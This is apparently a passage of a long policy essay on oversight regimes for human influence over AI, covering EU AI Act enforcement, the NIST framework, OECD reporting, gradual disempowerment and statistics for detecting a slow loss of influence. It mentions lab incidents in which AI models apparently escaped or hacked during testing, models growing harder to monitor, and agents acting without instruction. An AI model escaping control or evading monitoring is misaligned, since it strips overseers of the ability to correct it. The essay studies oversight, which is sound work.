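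In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). This counts in the regime's favour, because an office that depended entirely on developers' goodwill would have been more likely to accept what it was given.

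The incidents also exposed a dispute about what the law covers. Constantin reports lawyers' view that the Act does not cover testing because it exempts research. Under the code's safety chapter, however, signatories agree to track and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including development before release. A signatory might therefore have promised to report an escape that the Act does not cover. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could not fine it for breaking that promise, and a company that has not signed the code would not have made the promise.

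The Commission had sent both companies further questions by late November. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Putting the same questions to two competitors is the nearest the AI Office has publicly come to a common measure. The Office will have to read the answers carefully, because a company that searches its logs thoroughly will find more incidents than one that doesn't.

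### Filling in an open norm

Commitment 8 of the safety chapter requires developers to define who is responsible for managing systemic risk. It is an open norm, meaning that it sets the aim and leaves the details to whoever applies it. Each company has to assign four jobs: overseeing risk management, owning the risk, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and giving assurance that the risk management works. The company can divide these jobs to suit its structure. The code describes one arrangement that will normally be enough, in which, for example, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development.

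In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret the commitment. It examines the commitment's wording, purpose and surrounding law, and compares the measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries. From this it derives priorities for developers and a detailed checklist for dividing up the four jobs.

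Guidance of this kind is useful, and producing it doesn't require renegotiating the code. But the water directive's guidance drew on the experience of pilot river basins, whereas the method described for this report relies on legal reasoning and lessons from other industries. The AI Office already holds the frameworks in which developers explain how they have divided the jobs. A second edition could compare those arrangements and report, for instance, at which companies the person monitoring risk has delayed a release. Otherwise, developers may start appointing people to fit the checklist.

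### Which risks count

Every developer covered by the safety chapter must consider four named risks, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
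- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do.

A slow loss of human influence does not fit well under any of the risks named in the code. For example, hundreds of town councils might let a model draft their decisions, and councillors might gradually stop amending the drafts. The councils could still switch the model off, and the model would not have deceived anyone.

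The chapter's wider categories are more promising. Developers must also look for other risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and the examples they must draw on include economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power. The drafters say that developers should extrapolate current adoption rates when identifying systemic risks. A company that extrapolated adoption by town councils might well find cause for concern.

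The developer would then have to apply three further tests. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the model. The first test is the main obstacle, because if a cheaper, older model can draft council decisions just as well, the risk is not specific to the most advanced models and the developer can leave it out. Much of the influence that people lose to AI may go to ordinary models that are used very widely.

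The chapter also lists characteristics that contribute to a risk being systemic. Gradual disempowerment would have several of them, since it grows with a model's reach, can trigger other losses and is hard to reverse. But speed is also on the list, and gradual disempowerment is slow, which makes it less likely to count as systemic. The developer is the first to judge whether a risk is systemic, and it has little incentive to conclude that its customers rely on its product too much.

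But the necessary data may exist. At the July taskforce meeting, the AI Office presented ways of analysing how people use models after release. The same analysis could show whether councillors were still changing the drafts. A revised code could require developers to report a few such figures even without proof that frontier capabilities caused the trend.

### Revision and dependence on the firms

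The AI Office has said it will review the code at least every two years, so the first review would come by July 2027. Technological developments, changes in the risks or experience with the Act could prompt an earlier update. In September 2026 the Commission was still offering the original text. The chairs of the safety chapter had asked for a regular timetable and, in rare cases, emergency updates that could take effect immediately. The AI Office has promised a slower process, in which it will send any new text to signatories for consideration and invite them to sign again. A developer that dislikes a stricter measure can decline to sign, but it would then have to prove its compliance another way.

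The companies being regulated have this choice and know the most about the models, so critics have reason to doubt how freely the code can change. Stockreiter (2025) makes a broader criticism in *The “Governance Turn” in EU Digital Policy*, based on legal analysis and 16 interviews with officials, experts and civil society representatives. She argues that the Act's instruments come largely from internal market law, deal poorly with harm to society, and leave technology companies considerable room for manoeuvre. In an open letter, which Uuk summarises, three civil society organisations object that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They urge the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations and to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

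The charge is stronger for evidence than for expertise. Independent experts wrote the code, and the Scientific Panel has 60 members, most of them academics. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about loss-of-control incidents, model monitoring, and self-improving AI systems. Three of the nine people who led work on the safety chapter sit on the panel. They know what the text was meant to do, but they may be slower than outsiders to see where it has failed.

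The drafters supported a safety unit of 100 people in the AI Office, but Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* put it at just over 40 in June 2026. The Office still depends mainly on the companies for evidence. During 2026 the Commission had to hold talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about access to their models, and The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* describes Anthropic's cooperation as harder to obtain. Since August the Commission has been able to demand access, and the Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on the models. These channels are valuable because they let the Office hear about a problem from someone other than the developer responsible for it.

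Revision can still be useful when it relies on reports from firms. The tuna fleets also supplied much of the knowledge that saved the dolphins, but observers on the boats counted the deaths, and the fleets could not veto the American embargo. For the 2027 review, the AI Office could publish an anonymised comparison of the frameworks and incident reports it has received, and say which of the code's measures each finding supports or undermines. Signatories could still refuse the new text, but the evidence would be public when they did.

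## The NIST framework: local discretion without a duty to report

The EU's AI Office can demand documents from the companies it supervises, but organisations that develop or use AI don't have to send anything to NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which Congress requested in a 2020 law, is voluntary guidance for all such organisations, whatever their sector. Its broad aim is trustworthy AI, which NIST breaks down into seven characteristics, such as safety, fairness and accountability.

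The framework groups the work of managing risk into four functions:

- **Govern:** decide who is responsible for AI, what the organisation's policies are and how much risk it will accept.
- **Map:** describe what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- **Measure:** test the system before and during use, and record any risks that nobody can measure.
- **Manage:** decide whether to go ahead, respond to the most serious risks, and plan for incidents and for switching the system off.

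Organisations can choose among the detailed items under each function and apply them in almost any order. They also set their own risk tolerance, so two employers could follow the framework equally well even if one accepted five times as many errors as the other.

A profile adapts the framework to one sector, technology or use. NIST publishes some profiles, but users can write their own, and there is no set template. A "current profile" describes how an organisation manages AI now, and a "target profile" describes how it wants to manage it. The organisation uses the differences between the two to make a list of things to do.

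### A hospital writes a profile

Suppose a hospital wants a generative model to summarise the records of patients who move between wards. It starts from NIST's generative AI profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), which describes 12 risks. One is confabulation, in which a model confidently presents false content. NIST gives the example of a false patient summary that leads doctors to the wrong diagnosis. Another risk covers over-reliance on AI.

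Under Govern, the hospital makes its medical director responsible and decides that the new summaries must be no worse than the old ones. Under Map, it notes that many records include scanned letters, which the model may misread. Under Measure, it needs a human baseline, which NIST recommends for systems that replace human work. Reviewers find serious errors in eight of 200 summaries written by doctors (4%) and in six of 200 that the model drafted and a doctor approved (3%). Several of the six left out an allergy mentioned only in a scanned letter. Under Manage, the hospital goes ahead but has nurses confirm allergies with the patient.

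A nearby hospital may never hear about this careful work. The framework encourages its users to tell affected people and other organisations involved with a system about incidents, so the first hospital might tell the software company. But nobody checks whether it does, and NIST doesn't collect the results.

The hospital also can't tell from its own results whether the model helped. With samples this small, the margin of error on the difference between 4% and 3% is about 3.6 percentage points either way. If 50 similar hospitals ran the same test and pooled their results, the margin would shrink to about half a point, small enough to detect a one-point difference. They would have to define a serious error in the same way, but the framework leaves that definition to each hospital.

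The baseline will also be hard to recover. After five years, there may be few summaries that doctors wrote unaided, and few young doctors who have written many. Each hospital may still have its own baseline figure on file, but nobody will have national figures unless someone collects them while doctors still write the summaries themselves.

### Profiles and revisions up to late 2026

| Profile | Publisher | Status |
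|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | NIST | Published July 2024 |
| AI and human rights | US State Department | Published 2024; later dropped from NIST's main framework page |
| Cyber AI | NIST | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |
| Critical infrastructure | NIST | Concept note, April 2026 |

The cyber profile adapts NIST's separate Cybersecurity Framework to AI. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) proposes a profile for operators of systems such as power and water networks. A January 2025 copy of the framework's page (NIST, 2025) included the human rights profile, but the June 2026 version (NIST, *AI Risk Management Framework*) did not.

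In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. A risk-management guide, *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), found no formal new version by March 2026, and NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still described a revision as in progress that August. The order could matter for human influence because one of the categories it affects, on workforce diversity, also contains the item on who oversees AI systems and how. NIST can easily keep that item but would have to move it elsewhere in the framework.

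On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. NIST began changing its wording the next day. The definition could matter more than the name if it changes which systems later guidance covers.

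An elected government has the right to change its agencies' priorities, and its ability to do so is a form of human influence. But neither order was a response to what users had learned from applying the framework.

### Who reports, and who compares?

The framework does well on the first two of the five test questions. More than 240 organisations helped to develop it over 18 months, and its goal is provisional, since NIST calls the framework a "living document". Users have about as much discretion as they could want.

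No user must report outcomes, and no body compares them. NIST left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future activities. The framework partly passes the fifth test because it does change, but the changes don't have to be based on users' results. NIST plans a formal review with outside input by 2028 and accepts comments on the framework's companion playbook at any time.

A revision therefore depends on comments, workshops and volunteers. NIST (2026) counted more than 1,400 comments on the draft cyber profile and held a workshop on it. For the critical infrastructure profile, NIST invited all stakeholders to join a group that will give it feedback, according to ANSI (2026), which coordinates private standard-setting in the United States. Participants are often well informed. When NIST asked about the security of AI agents, Anthropic and Microsoft pointed out that existing federal definitions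 of an incident don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm, according to a summary by the Technology Policy Institute (2026).

The participants are self-selected. A software company can pay someone to read drafts and fly to workshops, but a rural hospital probably can't. A nurse who has stopped questioning the summaries has no reason to comment. More comments would not fix this, because even 1,400 comments from people with the time and a reason to respond are a poor guide to what happens in an ordinary ward.

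### The case for asking nothing

There are good reasons for this design. NIST has no power to fine anyone, so an organisation can admit a weakness in its own profile without handing evidence to its regulator. The governments that hid bad workplace safety from the EU's information agency feared handing over such evidence. The framework is also free, and a small charity can use just a few parts of it. A mandatory version would have required a fight in Congress and might have locked in measures in 2023 that were useless by 2026.

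Supporters also point to wide uptake, for which there is indirect evidence such as Japanese and Arabic translations and the number of laws that refer to the framework. But without reports, nobody knows how many organisations use it, or whether they use more than its vocabulary. The framework's protection for candour is also limited, since it does not stop a court from ordering a company to hand over its risk records.

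Freedom from enforcement also hasn't led companies to share much. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, started with the hope that companies and governments would contribute their own incident data. After eight years, this has not happened as hoped, according to an essay on the database's own site. A firm benefits from being candid internally, but other firms learn from that candour only if someone passes on the information.

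NIST has started to address part of the gap. In October 2026, it and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which advises organisations that train or test powerful agents to notify the government of incidents and share information publicly. The advice is voluntary, and the main type of incident it covers is an agent taking significant actions without being instructed to, so a hospital that deliberately hands a task over to an AI would have nothing to report. For AI incidents more generally, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed information sharing as future work in November.

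### State laws that reward users

Some states have attached legal consequences to the framework. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required deployers of high-risk systems to run a risk management programme and named the NIST framework as one standard for judging that programme. A company that found and fixed its own violation could use compliance with the framework as a defence. If it discovered that a system had caused unlawful discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general. The law is useful as a design, but it has no results because the legislature reopened it and postponed it before it could take effect.

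Texas passed a narrower law in 2025, which gives a company a defence if it discovers a violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. This gives companies a reason to look for faults, but not to publish them. The state will usually see a company's records only when it investigates that company, so it will have too few records, mostly from suspected violators, to compare companies well.

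Both laws refer to the latest version of NIST's text, which keeps them current without a new vote. But a revision ordered in Washington can also change what protects a company in Texas, even if no Texan has reported a problem with the old version.

### Federal inventories

Federal agencies do have to report how they use AI. A 2020 executive order required most civilian agencies to list their uses, and Congress later put the duty into law. Agencies send the lists to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, and publish most of the entries. Under OMB's 2025 rules, agencies must also test and monitor high-impact uses, provide human oversight, and stop using any system that doesn't meet the requirements unless a senior official grants a waiver.

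A common list makes it possible to track changes across the government. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, compared 11 agencies and found that their listed uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and that uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. The GAO had earlier found errors or gaps in the inventories of 15 of 20 agencies, and OMB issued more detailed reporting instructions in 2024. The clearest improvement was in the reporting, as with EU water law.

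The inventories count uses, so a tool that tidies up emails and one that helps decide benefit claims each add one to the total. A change in the total therefore doesn't show whether officials have lost influence. To show that, an inventory would need to record how many decisions each system affects and what people still do in them.

Bank supervision is a more direct way to find out. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, has given its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of AI, including human controls, performance monitoring and independent challenge. Examiners can ask to see how a control works, and an agency that examines many banks is well placed to notice which controls fail. Most hospitals and employers have no equivalent examiner for their use of AI.

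### The Hiroshima reports

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has run a voluntary reporting scheme for AI developers since February 2025. The scheme grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, through which the G7 countries agreed in 2023 on a code of conduct with 11 actions. Participants answer a common questionnaire on seven themes, including risk evaluation, incident management and the labelling of AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes their answers.

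Twenty organisations submitted reports in the first round. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, several large Japanese companies such as NEC and SoftBank, and smaller firms. No major Chinese developer submitted a report. Because the organisations were all asked the same questions, the OECD could compare their practices in an analysis published in September 2025. It found, for instance, that tools for tracing AI-generated content were concentrated among some of the larger companies.

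The answers don't allow a comparison of results, because they are mostly descriptions in the companies' own words and the OECD doesn't verify or score them. Two developers can both report that they attack their models before release to find weaknesses, without disclosing how many they found or whether they delayed the release.

Some participants said that answering the questions helped their teams coordinate, and a smaller company can now copy a practice from a larger one. These benefits are inside firms, however, and there is little sign that the first round led the G7 to alter any of the code's 11 actions. The scheme has added public reports and some comparison to the kind of discretion that NIST allows, but nobody has to revise anything in response.

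### One page a year

The smallest addition that would connect users' results to revisions of the framework has two parts. Organisations that want a legal benefit from using the NIST framework would file a one-page report each year, giving one thing they had changed and a few results defined the same way for everyone using a given profile. NIST would then publish a comparison and say which part of the profile it was revising in response, or why it was revising nothing. A state could start this on its own by offering its legal defence only to companies that file, and other users could continue as before.

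The direct cost would be small, about $6 million a year on rough assumptions. If 1,000 organisations each spent 40 hours a year on the return at $100 an hour, that would cost $4 million. Ten analysts to check and compare the returns, at $200,000 each including overheads, would add $2 million. The sampling would cost extra if the hospital didn't already do it.

The larger drawback would be that organisations might report less candidly. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation at NIST's May 2026 workshop on incidents, distinguishes continuous information sharing, which is for collective learning, from formal notifications to a government authority. The return would have to be used only for learning, so the state would need to promise not to use its figures to prosecute the organisation that filed them. Prosecutors would lose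 some easy evidence, but they don't have those figures now.

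## Choosing goals and measures for human influence

A yearly report from AI users would help only if it included the right figures. Most available figures measure how much people use AI, but heavy use doesn't by itself mean that people have lost influence. A designer needs an account of how people might lose influence before looking for better measures.

### How people could lose influence

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have influence partly through deliberate steering, such as voting, and partly because institutions depend on them. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it, but AI could remove it in the economy, culture and the state.

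People can buy what they want mainly because they earn wages. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US GDP at about 60% for over a century, and consumer spending at about 70% of GDP. If AI does most work more cheaply, wages fall and firms have less reason to cater to ordinary customers. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to a faster rival that doesn't. Employers and students also have less reason to invest in skills that AI may soon replace, so those skills may become scarce before AI can do the work.

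Ideas have always needed people to spread them. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, which limited the damage. If AI systems write, recommend and discuss most of what circulates, a harmful idea could survive without healthy human communities to spread it.

States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the need for skilled workers and motivated armies encouraged governments to fund schools and extend political rights. Police officers can also refuse an order, and officials can apply a harsh rule leniently. A government that got its revenue from taxes on AI companies and automated its police would depend less on all these people.

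The main evidence for this last step comes from rentier states, which get their income largely from sources such as oil and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI use before governments lose interest in their citizens, gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples. Its claim that most people in such countries live in abject poverty isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, probably because it already had strong institutions. The comparison is therefore better evidence for acting early than for inevitable decline.

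A loss of human influence in one domain can also cause losses in the others. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. People can still buy food, but they now depend on the state for money, while the state no longer depends on them for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Companies that grow rich from AI can also spend more on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did. An oversight regime that measured only household incomes would miss both effects.

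### Would people really lose control?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes its author calls very rough, objects that people will still own the companies and the machines. If AI earns no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital, and AI can invest it for them. This is a good reply to the claim that AI will end up with the money. But ownership depends on a state willing to enforce it, and most people own little capital. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which started in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution.

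The notes make a similar point about culture, arguing that people with money will still decide which films and ideas succeed. Kulveit and colleagues answer that culture shapes what people want, so customers are a weaker check than they appear.

The notes also ask how presidents and the heads of AI companies could lose power if they had honest AI advisers to warn them and were few enough to coordinate. The author guesses that everyone losing influence, even though AI reliably does what people intend, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what people intend. This doubt about the most extreme scenario seems reasonable, but people outside the small group that keeps control could still lose their influence. A total for all humans is therefore not enough to measure influence, because the human share of income would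 stay the same if a thousand owners received what a hundred million workers used to earn.

A more basic objection is that handing tasks to AI may increase human control. People who hire a good lawyer usually gain influence over their case, and a capable, trustworthy AI could give the same influence to people who can't afford one. Kulveit and colleagues partly agree, since they suggest developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. They list the difference between helpful support and harmful displacement as an open research question. Much depends on whether people can tell when a delegate stops serving them, and can then replace it. For example, a council probably gains control when it uses AI to compare 20 versions of a housing rule, but it may lose some if it approves the only version the AI offers.

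Finally, the notes propose leaving most of the problem until it appears, because people will then understand it better and have stronger AI to help. Experimentalists also expect to learn as they go. But waiting works only if someone is measuring the change and people can still act on the results, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that the change may damage the usual means of correcting it. Collecting a few figures now takes little effort, and some of them can't be reconstructed later.

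### A goal that allows delegation

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. A framework goal could apply that idea to particular institutions: *people can challenge and change how the economy, culture and the state treat them, and can take back decisions they have handed to AI.* With this wording, people can delegate as much as they like without first agreeing on which jobs humans should keep.

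In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) offer a more mathematical way to describe who can change a decision. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions (groups whose agreement settles the outcome) are distributed, how small they can be, and who belongs to the smallest ones.

Suppose three officials decide benefit appeals by majority vote. Any two of them form a smallest decisive coalition, so there are three such pairs, all human. If an AI system takes one seat, only one of the three pairs is entirely human. If a second AI system takes another seat, the two systems can decide every appeal without the remaining official. In the end state Moon and Boudreaux describe, a single smallest coalition decides everything.

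Counting votes works well where the votes are visible. But AI can also reduce human influence less visibly, by shaping the options that reach people. The three officials could keep all their seats while an AI system chose which appeals they saw, and a count of votes would show no change.

### Measures for each domain

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several indicators, including labour's share of GDP, unsupervised spending by AI and the proportion of popular content that AI creates. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public website, already collects indicators for the economy, culture and society. But *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that many proposed measures don't distinguish uses of AI that give people more power from uses that take it away. The last column of this table makes that distinction.

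| Domain | Measure | Who could report it | What it misses | What a change would signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of national income | Statistics office | Who owns the rest | Possible loss of influence, among other causes |
| Economy | Spending by AI without a person's approval | Banks, large firms | Limits that owners set in advance | Use of AI |
| Culture | Share of popular content made mainly by AI | Platforms, broadcasters | Who chose the message | Use of AI |
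| Culture | Share of AI conversations likely to distort users' beliefs or choices | AI developers | What users do afterwards | Possible loss of influence by individuals |
| State | Decisions taken without human review | Public agencies | Whether review or appeal works | Use of AI |
| State | How often staff overrule AI advice, and whether they were right | Agencies, with outside reviewers | Options the AI never showed them | Loss of influence, if staff miss more errors |
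| State | Share of public revenue from taxing labour | Finance ministry | Other ways the state needs people | Possible loss of citizens' leverage |
| State | Time needed to run a service without AI | Agencies, after a drill | Whether leaders would choose to do it | Loss of the ability to reverse |

The retailer's recruiters overruled their CV-sorting software less and less, which could have been good or bad news. A rough formula shows why:

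overrule rate = (AI's error rate × share of errors staff catch) + (share of correct advice × share of it staff wrongly reject)

Suppose the AI gives wrong advice in 10% of cases, and staff catch 90% of the errors and wrongly reject 1% of the correct advice. They then overrule the AI in 9.9% of cases. If the AI improves until it is wrong only 2% of the time, the overrule rate falls to 2.8%. If instead the AI stays the same but tired staff catch only 20% of its errors, the rate falls to 2.9%. An agency that reported only the overrule rate could hardly tell these two situations apart.

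*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests separating them by sending the people who oversee an AI some cases they should flag. Staff in the first office would still catch about 90% of these planted errors, and staff in the second about 20%. A reader's comment on the post adds that oversight can also fail because an institution is slow to respond, or is unwilling to respond for fear of liability. Planted cases should therefore test both whether anyone notices the mistake and whether anyone corrects the decision.

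### What the existing data show

The largest direct study of this kind, *Who's in Charge?*, concerns individuals. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. One AI model discarded irrelevant conversations and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human rating.

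Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of any type, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Sharma and colleagues also found signs that some harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they had taken the kind of action they later regretted, such as sending a message the AI had written. These figures are probably underestimates, since few people return to a chatbot to report their regrets.

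Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over that period, including within the riskiest subjects. They couldn't determine why, but different people may have started leaving ratings. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, although ratings were well below average where users had acted on the advice and showed signs of regret. A regulator who relied on customer satisfaction could therefore mistake a growing problem for an improvement.

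Sharma and colleagues distinguish disempowerment from lost skills and from deference. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS, for example, is no less able to act on their values. But the researchers' measure can miss a loss of influence, since a person could hold accurate beliefs and act on them sincerely in a society that no longer needed or heeded that person.

A second set of data, on delegation, comes from the June edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (2026), which linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to samples of their sessions. Users who more often handed whole tasks to Claude were more optimistic about AI's effect on their pay and job security, and were as likely as others to report learning more. But people can lose skills without noticing, and Anthropic accepts that the data don't rule this out. The respondents were also far from typical, since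 about 30% worked in computing or mathematics and only 12% were women.

The way people delegate also depends on the product. When people wrote a blog post in Claude's chat and office tools, the median conversation had 13 rounds of exchange, while the median session in Claude Code, a programming agent, had a single human prompt. An agency that switched from a chatbot to an agent might therefore see its delegation figures jump even if its staff were as capable as before. The trend has also not always been towards delegation, as the March edition found a slight rise in collaborative use between November 2025 and February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

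A rule requiring people to review everything AI agents produce may not last. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Anthropic's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical employees half their working week, so staff built tools to monitor the agents. Anthropic adopted AI unusually early, but other employers may also have to choose between reading everything and relying on such tools. A count of unreviewed decisions would then rise almost everywhere. A regulator would learn more by testing whether the remaining review catches mistakes.

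All these figures come from one developer's users and staff, so they can't show how AI affects someone who never opens a chatbot but whose landlord, employer and city all use one. Local units would have to report those effects.

### Choosing a baseline

Unlike a stream, society has no undisturbed state to use as a reference condition, and people have always had unequal influence. A designer can still use three imperfect baselines.

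Measuring against a fixed baseline year makes slow change visible. If a city recorded how well caseworkers spotted errors in 2026, later officials could compare their own results with that figure instead of last year's. Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking the human part of decisive coalitions over time for the same reason. But caseworkers in 2026 might have been overworked or prejudiced, and a regime that tried to restore their habits would then protect bad practices.

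Setting a minimum level of human influence avoids treating the past as ideal. A legislature could decide that a person must be able to reverse any refusal of benefits within 30 days. Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum levels of human participation for high-stakes fields such as democratic government and critical infrastructure. However, institutions can decline a long way before reaching a minimum, and they may treat it as a target.

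The third baseline is a tested ability to take back work given to AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes losing influence from permanently losing any realistic means of restoring it, and notes that dependence needn't lead to either. A city that lets AI decide most claims but can take the work back next week is much safer than one that can't. The test has to be a practical drill, because a written emergency plan may rely on people who have retired. A successful drill shows that people could take over, but not that a government under pressure to save money would let them.

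The three baselines make up for some of one another's faults. Comparing against the fixed year can show a decline while the service is still above its minimum, and the drill can show that nobody could repair it. When their results conflict, the people affected should help decide which matters most.

### A worked goal for welfare decisions

Suppose a city decides 800 housing support claims a week. An AI system drafts each decision and a caseworker approves it. The national welfare ministry, the city council, caseworkers and a claimants' group agree on a provisional goal: *claimants and the council can challenge and change how the city decides claims, and staff can take over from the AI.* They choose four measures. The figures below are invented.

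| Measure | Before AI | Agreed minimum | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that staff find and correct | 90% | 80% | 62% |
| Appeals that a person decides within 30 days | 70% | 70% | 85% |
| Time for a new council rule to reach every decision | 60 days | 60 days | 5 days |
| Claims that staff can decide in a week without AI | 800 | 300 | 480 |

An outside auditor plants the errors in fictional claims, so that no real family loses its support. For "Before AI", the auditor planted them in drafts written by other caseworkers. The minimum of 300 claims covers the urgent cases, such as families about to lose their homes.

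The results are mixed, which a count of automated decisions would not have shown. The council can now change the rules much faster and claimants get quicker appeals, so AI has given both more control. But staff have become worse at spotting mistakes, and claimants who don't appeal depend on staff to catch them. The city could respond without removing the AI. In half its offices, caseworkers could write their own decision on one claim in ten before seeing the AI's draft. After six months, the city could compare how well staff in the two groups of offices spot planted errors, and then compare its approach with that of a city where staff examine only refusals.

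The drill result is above the minimum, but it also needs attention. The city can decide 480 claims a week by hand because it has 12 caseworkers who can each decide 40. If two retire each year and nobody replaces them, the city will be able to handle 400 claims a week after one year, 320 after two and 240 after three. It has to start training new caseworkers before then, while there are still experienced ones to teach them.

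## Whether local reports can reveal a society-wide loss

A city can plant mistakes in fictional welfare claims to check whether its caseworkers are missing more of them over time. Finding out whether people are losing influence across a whole country requires combining the results of many local units, because the national decline may be as slow as a point a year, while the error in each unit's report is several times larger.

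### Four hundred reports

Suppose 400 councils, hospitals and large employers each report once a year on the share of their decisions that people actually make rather than approve without looking. The true share falls by 1 percentage point a year everywhere. Each report has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, so about two thirds of reports are within 5 points of the true share.

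A unit that compares two of its reports has to allow for the error in both. At the usual 95% level, it can distinguish a fall from chance only if the fall is at least this large:

smallest detectable fall = 1.96 × √2 × standard error of one year's figure

For a single unit, this is 1.96 × 1.41 × 5, or about 14 points, which takes 14 years. Fitting a line through every yearly report, instead of comparing the first with the last, would shorten the wait to about ten years, but many of the staff who remember the old way of working would have left by then.

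If the reports' errors are independent, averaging them makes much smaller falls detectable. The standard error of the average would be 5 ÷ √400, or 0.25 points, so the smallest detectable fall would be 0.7 points and the decline would be detectable within a year.

But the errors probably aren't independent. Many units will follow the same guidance or use the same software to count decisions, and a change in either can push all their figures up or down in the same year. If the errors of any two units have a correlation of ρ, the formulas for n reports with a standard deviation of σ become:

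standard error of the average = σ × √([1 + (n − 1)ρ] ÷ n)

equivalent number of independent reports = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of only 0.05, the 400 reports are equivalent to about 19 independent ones (400 ÷ 20.95). Recruiting more units would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent reports cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ, or 20.

| Figure compared over time | Standard error | Years until the fall is detectable | Years for an 80% chance of detecting it |
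|---|---|---|---|
| One unit's report | 5 points | 13.9 | 19.8 |
| Average of 400, independent errors | 0.25 points | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Average of 400, errors correlated at 0.05 | 1.14 points | 3.2 | 4.5 |

The last column matters because a fall that just reaches the 95% threshold has about an even chance of passing the test. Using 2.8 instead of 1.96 in the formula gives the fall that has an 80% chance of passing.

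A small number of audits can avoid the problem of correlated errors in the reports. Twenty audits with independent errors as large as those in the reports would be slightly more informative than all 400 reports. The auditors should choose the 20 units at random and audit the same ones each year, because differences between units would otherwise add to the error.

Audits can also find a shared error that grows over time. If every unit overstates the human share by 10 points every year, the error cancels out in a comparison of two years. But if all the units gradually start counting more rubber-stamped decisions as human ones, even without intending to mislead, the reported share could stay level while the true share falls, and collecting more reports would not reveal the decline.

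Voluntary reporting adds a further error, since the units that report may differ from those that don't. *Missing data as data* gives a formula for the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate (*Missing data as data* applies it to self-reported health data):

equivalent random sample ≈ [f ÷ (1 − f)] × (1 ÷ r²)

Here f is the share of units that report, and r is the correlation between whether a unit reports and the value it would report. If 4,000 of a country's 40,000 employers reported and r was 0.1, their reports would estimate the national level about as well as a random sample of 11 employers.

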